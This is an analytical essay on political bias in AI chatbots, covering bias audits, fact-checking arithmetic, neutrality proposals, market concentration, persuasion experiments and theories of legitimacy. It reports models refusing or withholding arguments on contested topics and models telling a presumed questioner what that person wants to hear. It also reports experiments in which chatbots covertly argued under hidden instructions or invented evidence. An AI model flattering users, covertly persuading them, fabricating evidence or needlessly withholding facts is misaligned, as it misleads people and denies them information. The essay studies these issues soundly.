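Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for subtler differences. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, chose 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. They asked each model to argue for and against both. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

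GPT-5.5 also served as the judge. It scored how similar the rhetoric was within each pair (sentiment consistency) and how useful each answer was (helpfulness consistency). The second score helps identify models that achieve balance by hedging everything. Among the leading commercial models, Grok 4.1 Fast did best, with 47.4% for sentiment and 87.6% for helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3%, and the newer Grok 4.3 scored only 25.2% and 71.5%.

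These low scores show uneven treatment but not which side it favoured, because the judge recorded the size of a difference and not its direction. The test also assumes that both subjects in a pair deserve the same treatment, though an honest critic might well have more to say against one president than another.

Phan and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to be more consistent. For half the training, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and rewarded Qwen for landing midway between them. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a useless answer earned nothing however balanced it was. With about 1,000 training prompts, sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. By this measure, a small amount of training can reduce slant. But any lopsidedness in Gemini's answers shifted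 the midpoint that counted as balanced, and the midpoint between two partisan answers isn't necessarily true.

The researchers also repeated Anthropic's even-handedness test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 90%, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53%, whereas Anthropic had reported 96% for Grok 4. The model had changed, and the researchers may have set up the test differently, so a good score for one version doesn't reliably predict the score for the next.

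### Why the measures disagree

Political quizzes force a choice that chatbots often avoid in normal use. After a paper reported that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats on most of 62 quiz questions, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023) found that GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them when simply asked for one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models on a political quiz in 300 configurations and 14 languages. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format strongly affected the scores.

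A model can also agree with the left on general policy questions but not when voting on specific proposals. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions with those of 184 members of parliament. The further left a party was, the more the models agreed with it (average correlation −0.77). When the models were asked to vote on Swiss referenda, however, they came closest to two centre parties. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks more like caution about change than a political slant. Some models also changed their answers with the language of the question. Mistral's model gave consistent answers only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

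Models may adapt to the person they think is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left on three different instruments when the prompt gave no information about the user. When the prompt identified the user as a conservative Republican, their answers moved sharply to the right. Such shifts were eight times as large as shifts to the left. The researchers conclude that the models were partly telling a questioner they presumed to be left-leaning what that person wanted to hear. The shifts to the right could also be larger because a model that starts on the left has more room to move that way. Either way, Republicans who mention their party may get different answers from those that most tests record.

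The choice of judge also matters. Westwood and colleagues used thousands of voters, Rozado used a model for two of his four measures, and both companies used their own models. The evaluations also measured different things. An answer that contains no personal opinion and covers the main views could pass OpenAI's test but still seem left-leaning to a reader because of its examples. These differences help explain why evaluations disagree about Grok in particular. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that places Grok with the left-leaning majority and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight.

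No test can settle where the centre is. An American moderate's view on public health insurance would put a British politician on the right. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the term "political bias" on the grounds that bias can't be well defined if neutrality isn't. Still, phrase counts, quizzes and the judgments of voters from both parties have different weaknesses, and their results mostly agree. The chatbots tested up to 2025 probably did lean left of the American centre on questions of value, but how far that affects what models treat as false is a separate question.

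### Separating values from facts

A model's quiz score can reflect both its value leanings and its factual errors. David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, describe a way to separate the two in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, posted on the funding site Manifund.

They define *viewpoint preference* (VP) as a tendency to describe some views, people or institutions more favourably than others, whatever the facts. *Epistemic integrity* (EI) covers accurate recall, fair testing of hypotheses, an accurate grasp of others' views and well-calibrated forecasts. They combine the two in a formula for *ideological bias* (IB):

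IB = VP × (1 − EI)

A model with a viewpoint preference of 0.5 and an epistemic integrity of 0.8 would have an ideological bias of 0.1. If its epistemic integrity were perfect, its bias would be zero however strongly it favoured one side. That makes sense where the evidence favours one side, but makes less sense where the question is one of values. A model that got every fact and forecast right could recommend one party's position on the death penalty every time and still have a bias of zero under this formula.

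Their experiments are more useful than the formula. These "turnabout tests" keep the evidence the same and change only the political cues. In one group, 30 models judged things like mathematical proofs, code and CVs while the researchers varied the politics of the person behind them. Rozado reports only a modest average slant to the left, which shrank in more capable models. In the other group, the models judged evidence that was itself political, such as research designs, policy outcomes and the behaviour of protesters. The slant to the left was larger there, and more capable models did no better. Telling models to reason rigorously or to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the slant but didn't remove it.

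The second result bears directly on contested truth judgments. If a model finds flaws in a study that supports a conservative policy but overlooks the same flaws in one that supports a liberal policy, it will call too many conservative claims false, even if it never expresses an opinion. Rozado's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The comparison with people judging the same material is still to come, and people may well do worse.

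### What if one side makes more false claims?

Evidence from social media suggests that false claims don't circulate equally among supporters of both parties. Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 American election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were later suspended at 4.4 times the rate of those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But conservative users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, both when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites and even when only Republicans did. The researchers found a similar pattern in seven other datasets covering 16 countries. They concluded that a company could apply a neutral rule and still penalise more conservatives than liberals.

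The ratings by Republicans are good evidence against the complaint that liberal experts had decided which sites were bad. But the study rated sites rather than individual claims, and a low-rated site can publish true stories. It also measured what active users shared on social media, which may differ from what politicians say or what people ask a chatbot.

Counts based on fact-checks are open to a stronger objection, because someone chose which claims to check. In 2011 the political scientist Eric Ostermeier counted 98 statements by political figures that PolitiFact had rated false or worse over 13 months. Republicans had made 74 of them, although PolitiFact had checked about as many statements from each party. Ostermeier asked whether its journalists were picking out Republican statements that were likely to be rated false. His count can't be used to tell, because it would look the same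 if Republicans had made more false statements.

If one party's claims really were false more often, requiring a model to reject equal shares of both parties' claims would force it to make errors. Suppose that 60 of 100 claims from party A and 40 of 100 from party B are false. This is close to the proportions in the LIAR data, where 62% of Republican claims and 44% of Democratic ones count as false under PolitiFact's ratings. If a developer required its model to reject 50 claims from each party, even a model that could identify every false claim would have to accept 10 of A's false claims and reject 10 of B's true ones, making at least 20 errors in 200.

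A different quota doesn't help. If the model must reject *r* claims from each party, with *r* between 40 and 60, it has to accept 60 − *r* false claims from A and reject *r* − 40 true claims from B. The sum is always 20, and the quota only determines which kind of error the model makes:

| Rule | Rejected from A | Rejected from B | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
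| Reject only what is false | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject 40 from each | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Reject 50 from each | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reject 60 from each | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Same imperfect standard for both | 56 | 39 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The model in the last row catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, whichever party made them. Even so, it makes fewer errors than an all-knowing model with a quota. An auditor would find no difference between the parties by comparing error rates, but might call the model slanted after counting only rejections, which are 56 for one party and 39 for the other.

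This assumes that the labels are right. Suppose fact-checkers had wrongly labelled 10 of A's true claims false and 10 of B's false claims true. Each party would then actually have made 50 false claims, and a model that followed the labels exactly would make 20 errors. So a developer can't dismiss a complaint about unequal rejections just by pointing to its fact-checkers. It has to show that their rulings are accurate, for instance by having people from both parties check a sample.

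A skewed choice of claims does less harm than skewed labels. Even if journalists picked out A's worst statements, the 60 false ones are still false, and a model should reject them. But the sample isn't evidence that A is less honest in general, and training on it might teach a model to distrust anything that sounds like A.

### Approximations of neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be fully neutral. A moderate position is still a position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Strict neutrality may also be undesirable, because if one side's information is worse, a model has to include worse information to treat both sides equally. They propose eight approximations instead:

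| Approximation | What the model or developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Withholds useful facts, such as what rights a minority has |
| Avoidance | Gives related facts without answering | Can confuse the user, and the chosen fact may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which are reasonable, and weak views can look strong |
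| Output transparency | Labels a slanted answer as slanted | The user still gets the slanted answer |
| Uniform neutrality | Gives everyone the same answer, whatever it knows about them | Users can't choose, and everyone gets the same mistakes |
| Reflective neutrality | Matches the model's slant to the user's | Tells people what they already believe |
| System transparency | Publishes the model's overall slant | Leaves the slant in place and relies on disputed measures |
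| Neutrality through diversity | Keeps models with different slants in use | People may pick the model that agrees with them |

Fisher and colleagues rate these approaches on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's freedom to choose. None passes all five, but uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on freedom. But accuracy isn't one of the criteria, so a model that told every user that vaccines cause autism would count as uniformly neutral.

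OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules come closest to reasonable pluralism on questions of value. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a decision tree to choose among the approximations based on the type of question. They admit that a question like "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is hard to place. The model will answer yes if the tree classes the question as a matter of fact, but will survey opinions if the tree classes it as a political controversy.

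Stray proposes one rule, *maximum equal approval*, for all controversial questions. The developer shows possible answers to people on each side and asks whether each answer fairly includes their view alongside others. It then picks the answer with the highest approval rate among those that each side approves equally. To illustrate, Stray had a small Llama model write three answers to the question of whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One leaned towards no, one leaned towards yes, and one set out the arguments for both. Stray expects the rule to pick the third, though only a survey could confirm this.

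An advantage of the rule is that the people concerned, not the company, judge whether an answer is fair. It also allows a model to change people's minds. But partisans tend to see even careful reporting as hostile, so on a bitter question the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side. A model following the rule literally would also choose an answer that 60% of each side approves of over one that 70% of one side and 80% of the other approve of, even though the second has more approval on both sides. A developer could avoid this by maximising the lower of the two sides' approval rates.

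Stray's rule also requires someone to decide what counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, but is unsure whether that should ever include the belief that the Earth is flat. On factual questions, the number of people who believe something is a poor guide to whether it's true. Many people think that vaccines cause autism, and an answer wouldn't be safer for a child because they approved of it. The rule suits questions of value better, but a developer would first have to separate those from questions of fact, and many disputes involve both. For example, whether the war in Gaza is a genocide depends on what happened, what the people in charge intended and how one reads the legal definition.

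## Does this training amount to centralised speech governance?

Training a model to reject a claim changes what people hear when they ask the model about it, but doesn't stop anyone from making the claim. Speech governance includes rules about what many people can hear or find, so training a widely used model to reject a disputed claim counts. Whether that governance is centralised is harder to say, because it depends on how many developers people can choose from, how similar their models' answers are, and how much those answers change people's minds.

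### How training differs from content moderation

Moderators of a social network can remove a post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or attach a label that disputes it. Companies' practices vary, but training a model usually differs from moderation in these ways:

| | Removing a post | Demoting a post | Labelling a post | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose speech it affects | The poster's | The poster's | The poster's, by adding a reply | The company's own product's |
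| What the user sees | A gap, or nothing | Usually nothing | The post and the label | A finished answer, but not the decision behind it |
| Notice | Often, to the poster | Rarely | The label itself | Almost never for a single claim |
| Appeal | Often, to the company | Rarely | Sometimes | None beyond a feedback button |
| Reversibility | Restore the post | Lift the demotion | Delete the label | Retrain the model, or override it with a system prompt |
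| Reach | The post's readers | The post's readers | The post's readers | Everyone who asks, in every product that uses the model |

Training a chatbot to reject a claim restricts speakers less than removing their posts does. Facebook removed posts calling the COVID-19 virus man-made. If a chatbot denies the laboratory theory, the theory's supporters can still publish what they like, though they may lose readers who settle for the chatbot's answer.

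Training is harder for users to contest than the removal of a post. Someone whose post was removed in 2021 could often find out and complain, but a user who reads a model's confident denial has no sign that anyone made a decision. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* similarly argues that companies still curate content through chatbots, but more discreetly, because the model blends its sources into one answer instead of ranking them in a list.

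Users may not notice when a chatbot's answers change. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same policy questions to chatbots from Mistral, Google and Anthropic twice a day for 30 days, using their consumer apps. Three changes in the services shifted the answers with little or no visible sign on the screen. For example, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgments on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

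Labelling is the closest of the three to training, since it leaves the claim in place and adds a rebuttal. People can compare the two on X. Its users write labels called Community Notes, which X shows only after people who usually disagree have rated them helpful. Users can also ask Grok whether a post is true. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 such exchanges, describes Grok as a fast layer of checking that runs alongside Community Notes without coordination.

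Grok may be about as reliable as a human fact-checker. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites research in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). But xAI alone decides how to train Grok, whereas a Community Note needs support from people with different views. Other users can at least see and dispute Grok's public replies, which they can't do with answers in a private chat.

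### Few suppliers, many products

Three companies account for most chatbot use on the web. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT 56.6% of October's visits to the seven largest chatbots, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. These three shares alone give about 3,950. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Web visits leave out phone apps and AI built into other software, so the result is only a rough guide.

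Other measures give different shares. Fortune (2026) reported estimates from the data company Apptopia that ChatGPT had 45.3% of the app market and Gemini 25.2%. But *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites* (Loupia, 2026) reports that of every 100 people who reached a website from an AI assistant in August 2026, 95 came from ChatGPT and fewer than three from Gemini. Google had by then announced a billion monthly Gemini users, so most of them probably read its answers without clicking through to a source.

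This matters because a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine gives a list. Someone who searches for the origin of COVID-19 may see a headline for each side before opening anything, while someone who asks a chatbot sees the model's interpretation of the sources. Even when people click through from ChatGPT to other sites, 95% of those clicks go to a handful of sites, as Jarboe (2026) reports in *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*.

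Companies also reuse one model in many products. Google has built Gemini into Android phones, the Chrome browser, its search engine and its office software. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, so a person who checked ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's could be consulting the same model twice. A judgment that OpenAI or Google builds into a model can therefore reach people who never chose that model.

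### How far chatbots change beliefs

Concentration matters more because chatbots influence people's beliefs in most experiments. Participants in the experiments by Costello and colleagues rated their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model. The first three rows below come from separate experiments with 1,092, 814 and 818 people. The other rows come from one experiment with 1,272 people, in which the researchers also allowed the models to invent evidence.

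| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The last experiment also included GPT-5.2. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The same instruction therefore moved people in opposite directions depending on the model. People who fear the spread of falsehoods can take this as evidence that good training protects users, but it can also support concerns about developers' power by suggesting how much their choices matter.

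The effects are partly reversible. Belief fell below its starting level after a second conversation corrected the false claims, but in ordinary use nobody arranges a second conversation.

Conversation also seems to persuade better than a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants who talked with GPT-4o about a political issue changed their views 41% more than those who read a message it had written. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on people's actions as well as their views.

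All of these researchers arranged the conversation and told the model to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to normal life. They built a chatbot and had American voters use it for a month, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

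Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's views vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The smaller effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it. People who encountered it more often were no more persuaded.

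This is good evidence against the fear that a company could secretly swing opinion by inserting arguments into unrelated chats. It is weaker evidence about contested truth judgments, which take effect when someone asks about the disputed claim itself. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a question someone has asked may therefore have a modest, lasting effect. Nobody has yet run a comparable trial on a model trained to deny a currently disputed factual claim.

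### Nobody loses the right to speak

Defenders of developers correctly reply that a model's answer silences nobody, and "censorship" is a poor description of a company merely declining to have its own product endorse a theory. But governing speech also includes governing what people find. If a town library stocked books on only one side of a dispute, it would silence no author, but its readers would still have reason to complain, especially if the town had no other library.

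Another defence is that every model must answer somehow, so critics can't object merely because a developer has influenced an answer. Zhang, in *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas*, adds that falsehoods and biases come from the whole information ecosystem, so chatbot companies shouldn't have to manage them alone. Zhang argues that absolute truth is out of reach, so developers should train models to give competing viewpoints that are sufficiently justified.

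That proposal also shows the limit of the defence. A developer can't avoid shaping the answer about the laboratory theory, but it can choose between reporting the dispute and denying the theory. The need to answer doesn't explain why the developer chose denial or did so without telling anyone.

### Can people go elsewhere?

Critics of regulation rely mainly on competition. Mattox and Krosse, in *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry*, argue that rival models and public rankings will push companies towards openness, and that a government telling every model what to say would be far more dangerous. They cite a free-speech ranking of American universities, in which the top score rose from 64% in 2020 to nearly 80% in 2026. The rise is encouraging, but the ranking may not have caused it, and the average university may not have improved.

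People do move between chatbots. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of AI web traffic fell from roughly 76% to 53% in a year. In Apptopia's data, Grok's share of the app market grew from 1.6% to 15.2% between January 2025 and January 2026. Velez and colleagues also found that people in the hidden-persuasion group rated their slanted chatbot as more biased than people with the unmodified version rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 standard deviations).

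These numbers don't include people's reasons for switching. Price, speed and convenience probably matter more to most users than how a model treats disputed claims. TechRadar links Gemini's growth to its place in products that people already use, which suggests that some of that growth comes from defaults. Defaults are valuable to Google, which paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, according to one of its executives, who testified in 2023. A person can move from ChatGPT to the assistant already on their phone without comparing the two models' answers.

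Jarboe reports that people mostly use AI search in addition to Google, so search engines remain an alternative. Open models are another, since a university or newspaper could download one and build a chatbot with different rules, though most people would need someone else to build it for them. A downloaded model also comes with its original developer's judgments, as the refusals of Alibaba's Qwen3 illustrate.

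### When ten sources repeat one error

Rivals protect users from a model's mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose that a person checks a yes-or-no claim with ten sources, each of which is wrong 10% of the time, and believes the majority. If the sources err independently, the majority is wrong only when at least six of them fail at once. The probability is

Σ (from k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k) ≈ 0.000147

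where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k sources fail. That is about 0.015%, or one claim in 6,800. If all ten sources rely on the same model and repeat its answer, they fail together, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. The person has done just as much checking and gained nothing from it.

A false majority also becomes much more likely when only some of the sources rely on the same model. If five sources rely on one model and the other five are independent, a false majority requires only the model and one other source to be wrong. That happens about 4.1% of the time, roughly 280 times as often as with ten independent sources.

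Real models from different companies fall somewhere between these extremes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. This would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. The figure rests on only 17 problems, and people also fail together on hard problems. But Chen calculated from how often each pair of models failed together that all 67 should fail together on only 2.3% of the problems.

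Models often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another, about double the chance rate or more. More accurate models made more similar errors, so improving accuracy may not solve the problem.

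*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A second chatbot is therefore a much weaker check than a second person, at least on questions like these.

Contested claims have no agreed correct answers, so researchers can measure how far models agree on them but not whether they share an error. In Vasilyev's study, the chatbots scored 40 actions by the last four American administrations for their long-term effect on the country. In only about 4% of cases, two configurations asked on the same day gave opposite verdicts on whether an action helped or harmed the country. All of them gave Obama's actions the highest average score, followed by Biden's, then those of Trump's first and second terms. The models may agree because the evidence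 supports the ranking or because they share a slant. A Republican who distrusts one of these chatbots would get the same ranking from the others, though Vasilyev didn't test ChatGPT or Grok.

Other studies found more variety among models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, changing only the user's apparent politics. On abortion, GPT adapted its view to each user's politics, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the only pair of models that took the same stance on every issue.

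Researchers also dispute a broader claim that models share an "Artificial Hivemind" and give much the same answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best-known evidence for this claim is weaker than it looked, partly because nobody had measured how much people's answers vary. The paper still found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time, from 15 models, compared time to a river. Overall, models seem to vary in how they handle questions of value and to resemble one another more in their factual errors, and similarity in factual errors matters most for designated falsehoods.

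### Asking for the other side

Users can also press a model for another view, but this doesn't reliably produce one. Timoneda's scripted users pressed each system twice for a direct answer. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever was asking, which is reassuring when the model is right. On abortion, GPT mostly repeated the user's own opinion. Neither response helps someone who wants to know whether the model has treated an open question as settled.

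Asking directly for the arguments works better, and most of the models that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested provided them every time. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. A model trained to deny a claim may still explain the case for it, so the training doesn't prevent users from learning the other side. But users have to suspect that another side exists before they ask for it, and a flat denial gives them no reason to. The Rutgers study also found that users rarely ask for evidence.

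### When the label fits

The label "centralised speech governance" fits when one decision determines how most of the chatbots people use treat a claim, informed people still dispute that claim, and users can neither see the decision nor easily get around it. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* supports the last condition with the example of Myanmar. Facebook had far more power over what people believed there, because they had few other sources of information, than a company has in places with many sources.

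China comes closest to meeting these conditions, because one government sets the limits for every chatbot offered to the public. A single American company that trains its model to deny that the Earth is hollow doesn't meet them, since no informed person disputes the answer. A small developer with a strongly slanted model that few people use doesn't meet them either.

The large American developers are harder to classify. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write their own rules, and people can switch between their products, so "concentrated" describes the present market better than "centralised". That could change without any agreement between the companies. If all three trained their models on the same fact-checker's rulings, or told them to follow the same health agency, one outside body's mistake about the laboratory theory would reach nearly everyone who asked, and checking one chatbot against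 another would seem to confirm it.

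## What would give anyone the right to make these judgments?

Philosophers who write about legitimacy mostly have governments in mind. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) defines legitimacy as the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing commands because of the process that produced them. A government can jail people who disobey its commands, but OpenAI can't jail a user who ignores ChatGPT's answer about the origin of COVID-19, so it might seem to need no more permission than anyone else who voices an opinion.

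The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that the companies behind such systems exercise power, because the systems largely determine what people may know and have, and what their options are. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reports this view and adds that even a perfectly benevolent AI could provoke a crisis if people didn't accept its makers' right to set the rules. Unlike Estlund, Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people under a power, that the power is rightful. Researchers can measure that belief with a survey, but whether a company deserves it is a moral question, because the company might have won it through good advertising.

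### Does denying a claim silence it?

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that nobody may silence an opinion, even if everyone but one person thinks it is false. The opinion may be true, and those who suppress it "have no authority to decide the question for all mankind". If it is false, people still lose by not hearing it, because they understand the truth better when they have to defend it.

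Mill argued that people may act on a belief that has survived open attempts to refute it, but may not use their confidence in it to prevent those attempts. He was answering the objection that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on the strength of opinions that may be wrong, so they should also be free to ban opinions they are sure are harmful. Mill objected to deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not to feeling certain about the answer.

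A developer whose model denies the laboratory theory doesn't stop users from hearing it from its supporters. A model that also withholds the case for the theory is harder to defend. DeepSeek's refusals to explain the arguments on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre are closer to what Mill opposed.

Mill would still have found a chatbot's summary incomplete, because he thought people should hear an argument from someone who believes it, not only from their own teachers, who present it along with a refutation. A model that explains the laboratory theory and then rebuts it is doing what those teachers do. It could do better by pointing the user to a scientist who holds the theory.

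Mill made an exception for subjects such as geometry, where there is nothing to say on the wrong side, and he expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved. A model can therefore simply deny that the Earth is hollow. Even on settled questions, he wanted teachers to keep the difficulties in front of their students. For a chatbot, that might mean explaining how seismologists know what is inside the planet.

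A developer might justify having its model firmly deny a claim by saying that the claim is harmful. Mill argued that whether an opinion is harmful is as disputable as whether it is true, and needs just as much discussion. So a developer can't avoid examining the evidence on vaccines and autism by pointing to the danger of measles. Mill's argument is weaker when time is short, because he trusted discussion to correct errors eventually, and a parent may have to decide about a vaccine this week.

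### Reasons that everyone could accept

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) started from the fact that free and reasonable people go on disagreeing about religion, philosophy and morality. He concluded that people may properly use political power only when they sincerely think their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might accept them. It isn't enough for others to understand the reasons. Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand John Calvin's reasons for wanting him dead, but nobody could expect him to accept them.

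Rawls applied this standard to judges, officials and candidates for office when they discuss fundamental political questions. He expressly excluded civil society and "media of any kind". By his account, Google doesn't owe its users such reasons, although a democratic government that told Google what its model must deny might well owe them. To extend the standard to companies, someone would have to argue that the main chatbots have become part of what Rawls called the basic structure of society. People enter that structure only by birth and leave it only by death, but they can stop using a chatbot more easily.

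A developer that accepts the standard anyway would most naturally justify calling a claim false by saying that science has settled the matter. Rawls allowed citizens to appeal to the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". But as Jønch-Clausen and Kappel object in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, he didn't explain when science is uncontroversial or why controversial science shouldn't count. If any prominent dispute makes a conclusion controversial, then Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could disqualify the finding that vaccines don't cause autism just by disputing it.

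Badano and Bonotti argue in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* that citizens must share the standards for judging a reason, such as accuracy and consistency with other findings, but need not share the conclusion. Most people lack the training to apply those standards to virology, but Badano and Bonotti think it is enough that anyone of normal ability could have learned to follow the argument. On their account, a reason fails only if it rests on a gross error by the shared standards. By that test, the evidence on vaccines counts no matter who disputes it, while the CDC's demand that studies rule out any possibility of a link arguably fails.

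Under the same account, there are serious arguments for and against the theory that the virus came from a laboratory. Rawls expected such stand-offs over laws and thought citizens should settle them by voting. But a vote can't establish where a virus came from, so a developer that follows this reasoning has good grounds to describe the dispute rather than deny one side.

### Does knowing best give anyone the right to decide?

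Joseph Raz gave expertise a larger role, holding that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. Peter (2019) explains in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* that an authority passes Raz's test if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. A parent, for example, already has reason to protect a child from measles. If the parent would make fewer mistakes by trusting a model than by sorting through websites, Raz's test favours trusting the model, even if nobody voted for it.

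The test gives different results for different people. Raz thought a government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs, and a virologist likewise has little reason to defer to ChatGPT about viruses. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz also limited the test to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. People may reasonably want to decide for themselves whether to believe a government's account of a pandemic.

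A developer would also have to show that its model passes Raz's test. Published error rates could show this for claims with known answers, but not for the laboratory theory. Raz's argument therefore gives developers the least support on unsettled claims, where they need it most. *Authority and Expertise* raises the further difficulty that citizens in a society with many outlooks may have reason to follow different experts, or none.

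Estlund accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this settles who should rule. He calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. The philosopher Stephen Darwall similarly argues that a financial expert may know exactly how you should save for retirement but can't order you to do it. According to Peter, Raz conceded this and replied that expertise still matters when combined with other considerations, such as the need to coordinate.

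In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund explained that his question wasn't rhetorical. Some people can answer it satisfactorily, but "because I know best" isn't a satisfactory answer. The economist Bryan Caplan responded in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that it is at least a better answer than "because there are more of us". That is a fair criticism of simple majority rule, but Estlund doesn't justify power by the number of people who support it. He thinks expertise justifies power only if every qualified point of view could accept the claim to expertise. He disqualifies crazy and vicious points of view, but not all mistaken ones. Caplan suspected that this was circular, and the argument does depend heavily on who counts as qualified.

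People who distrust a developer's chosen experts often have sensible reasons. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* gives the example of African Americans who distrusted official advice on COVID-19 vaccines because medical institutions had excluded their communities and experimented on them. Their distrust didn't make the advice wrong, but on Estlund's view, a developer can't dismiss them by saying its experts know best.

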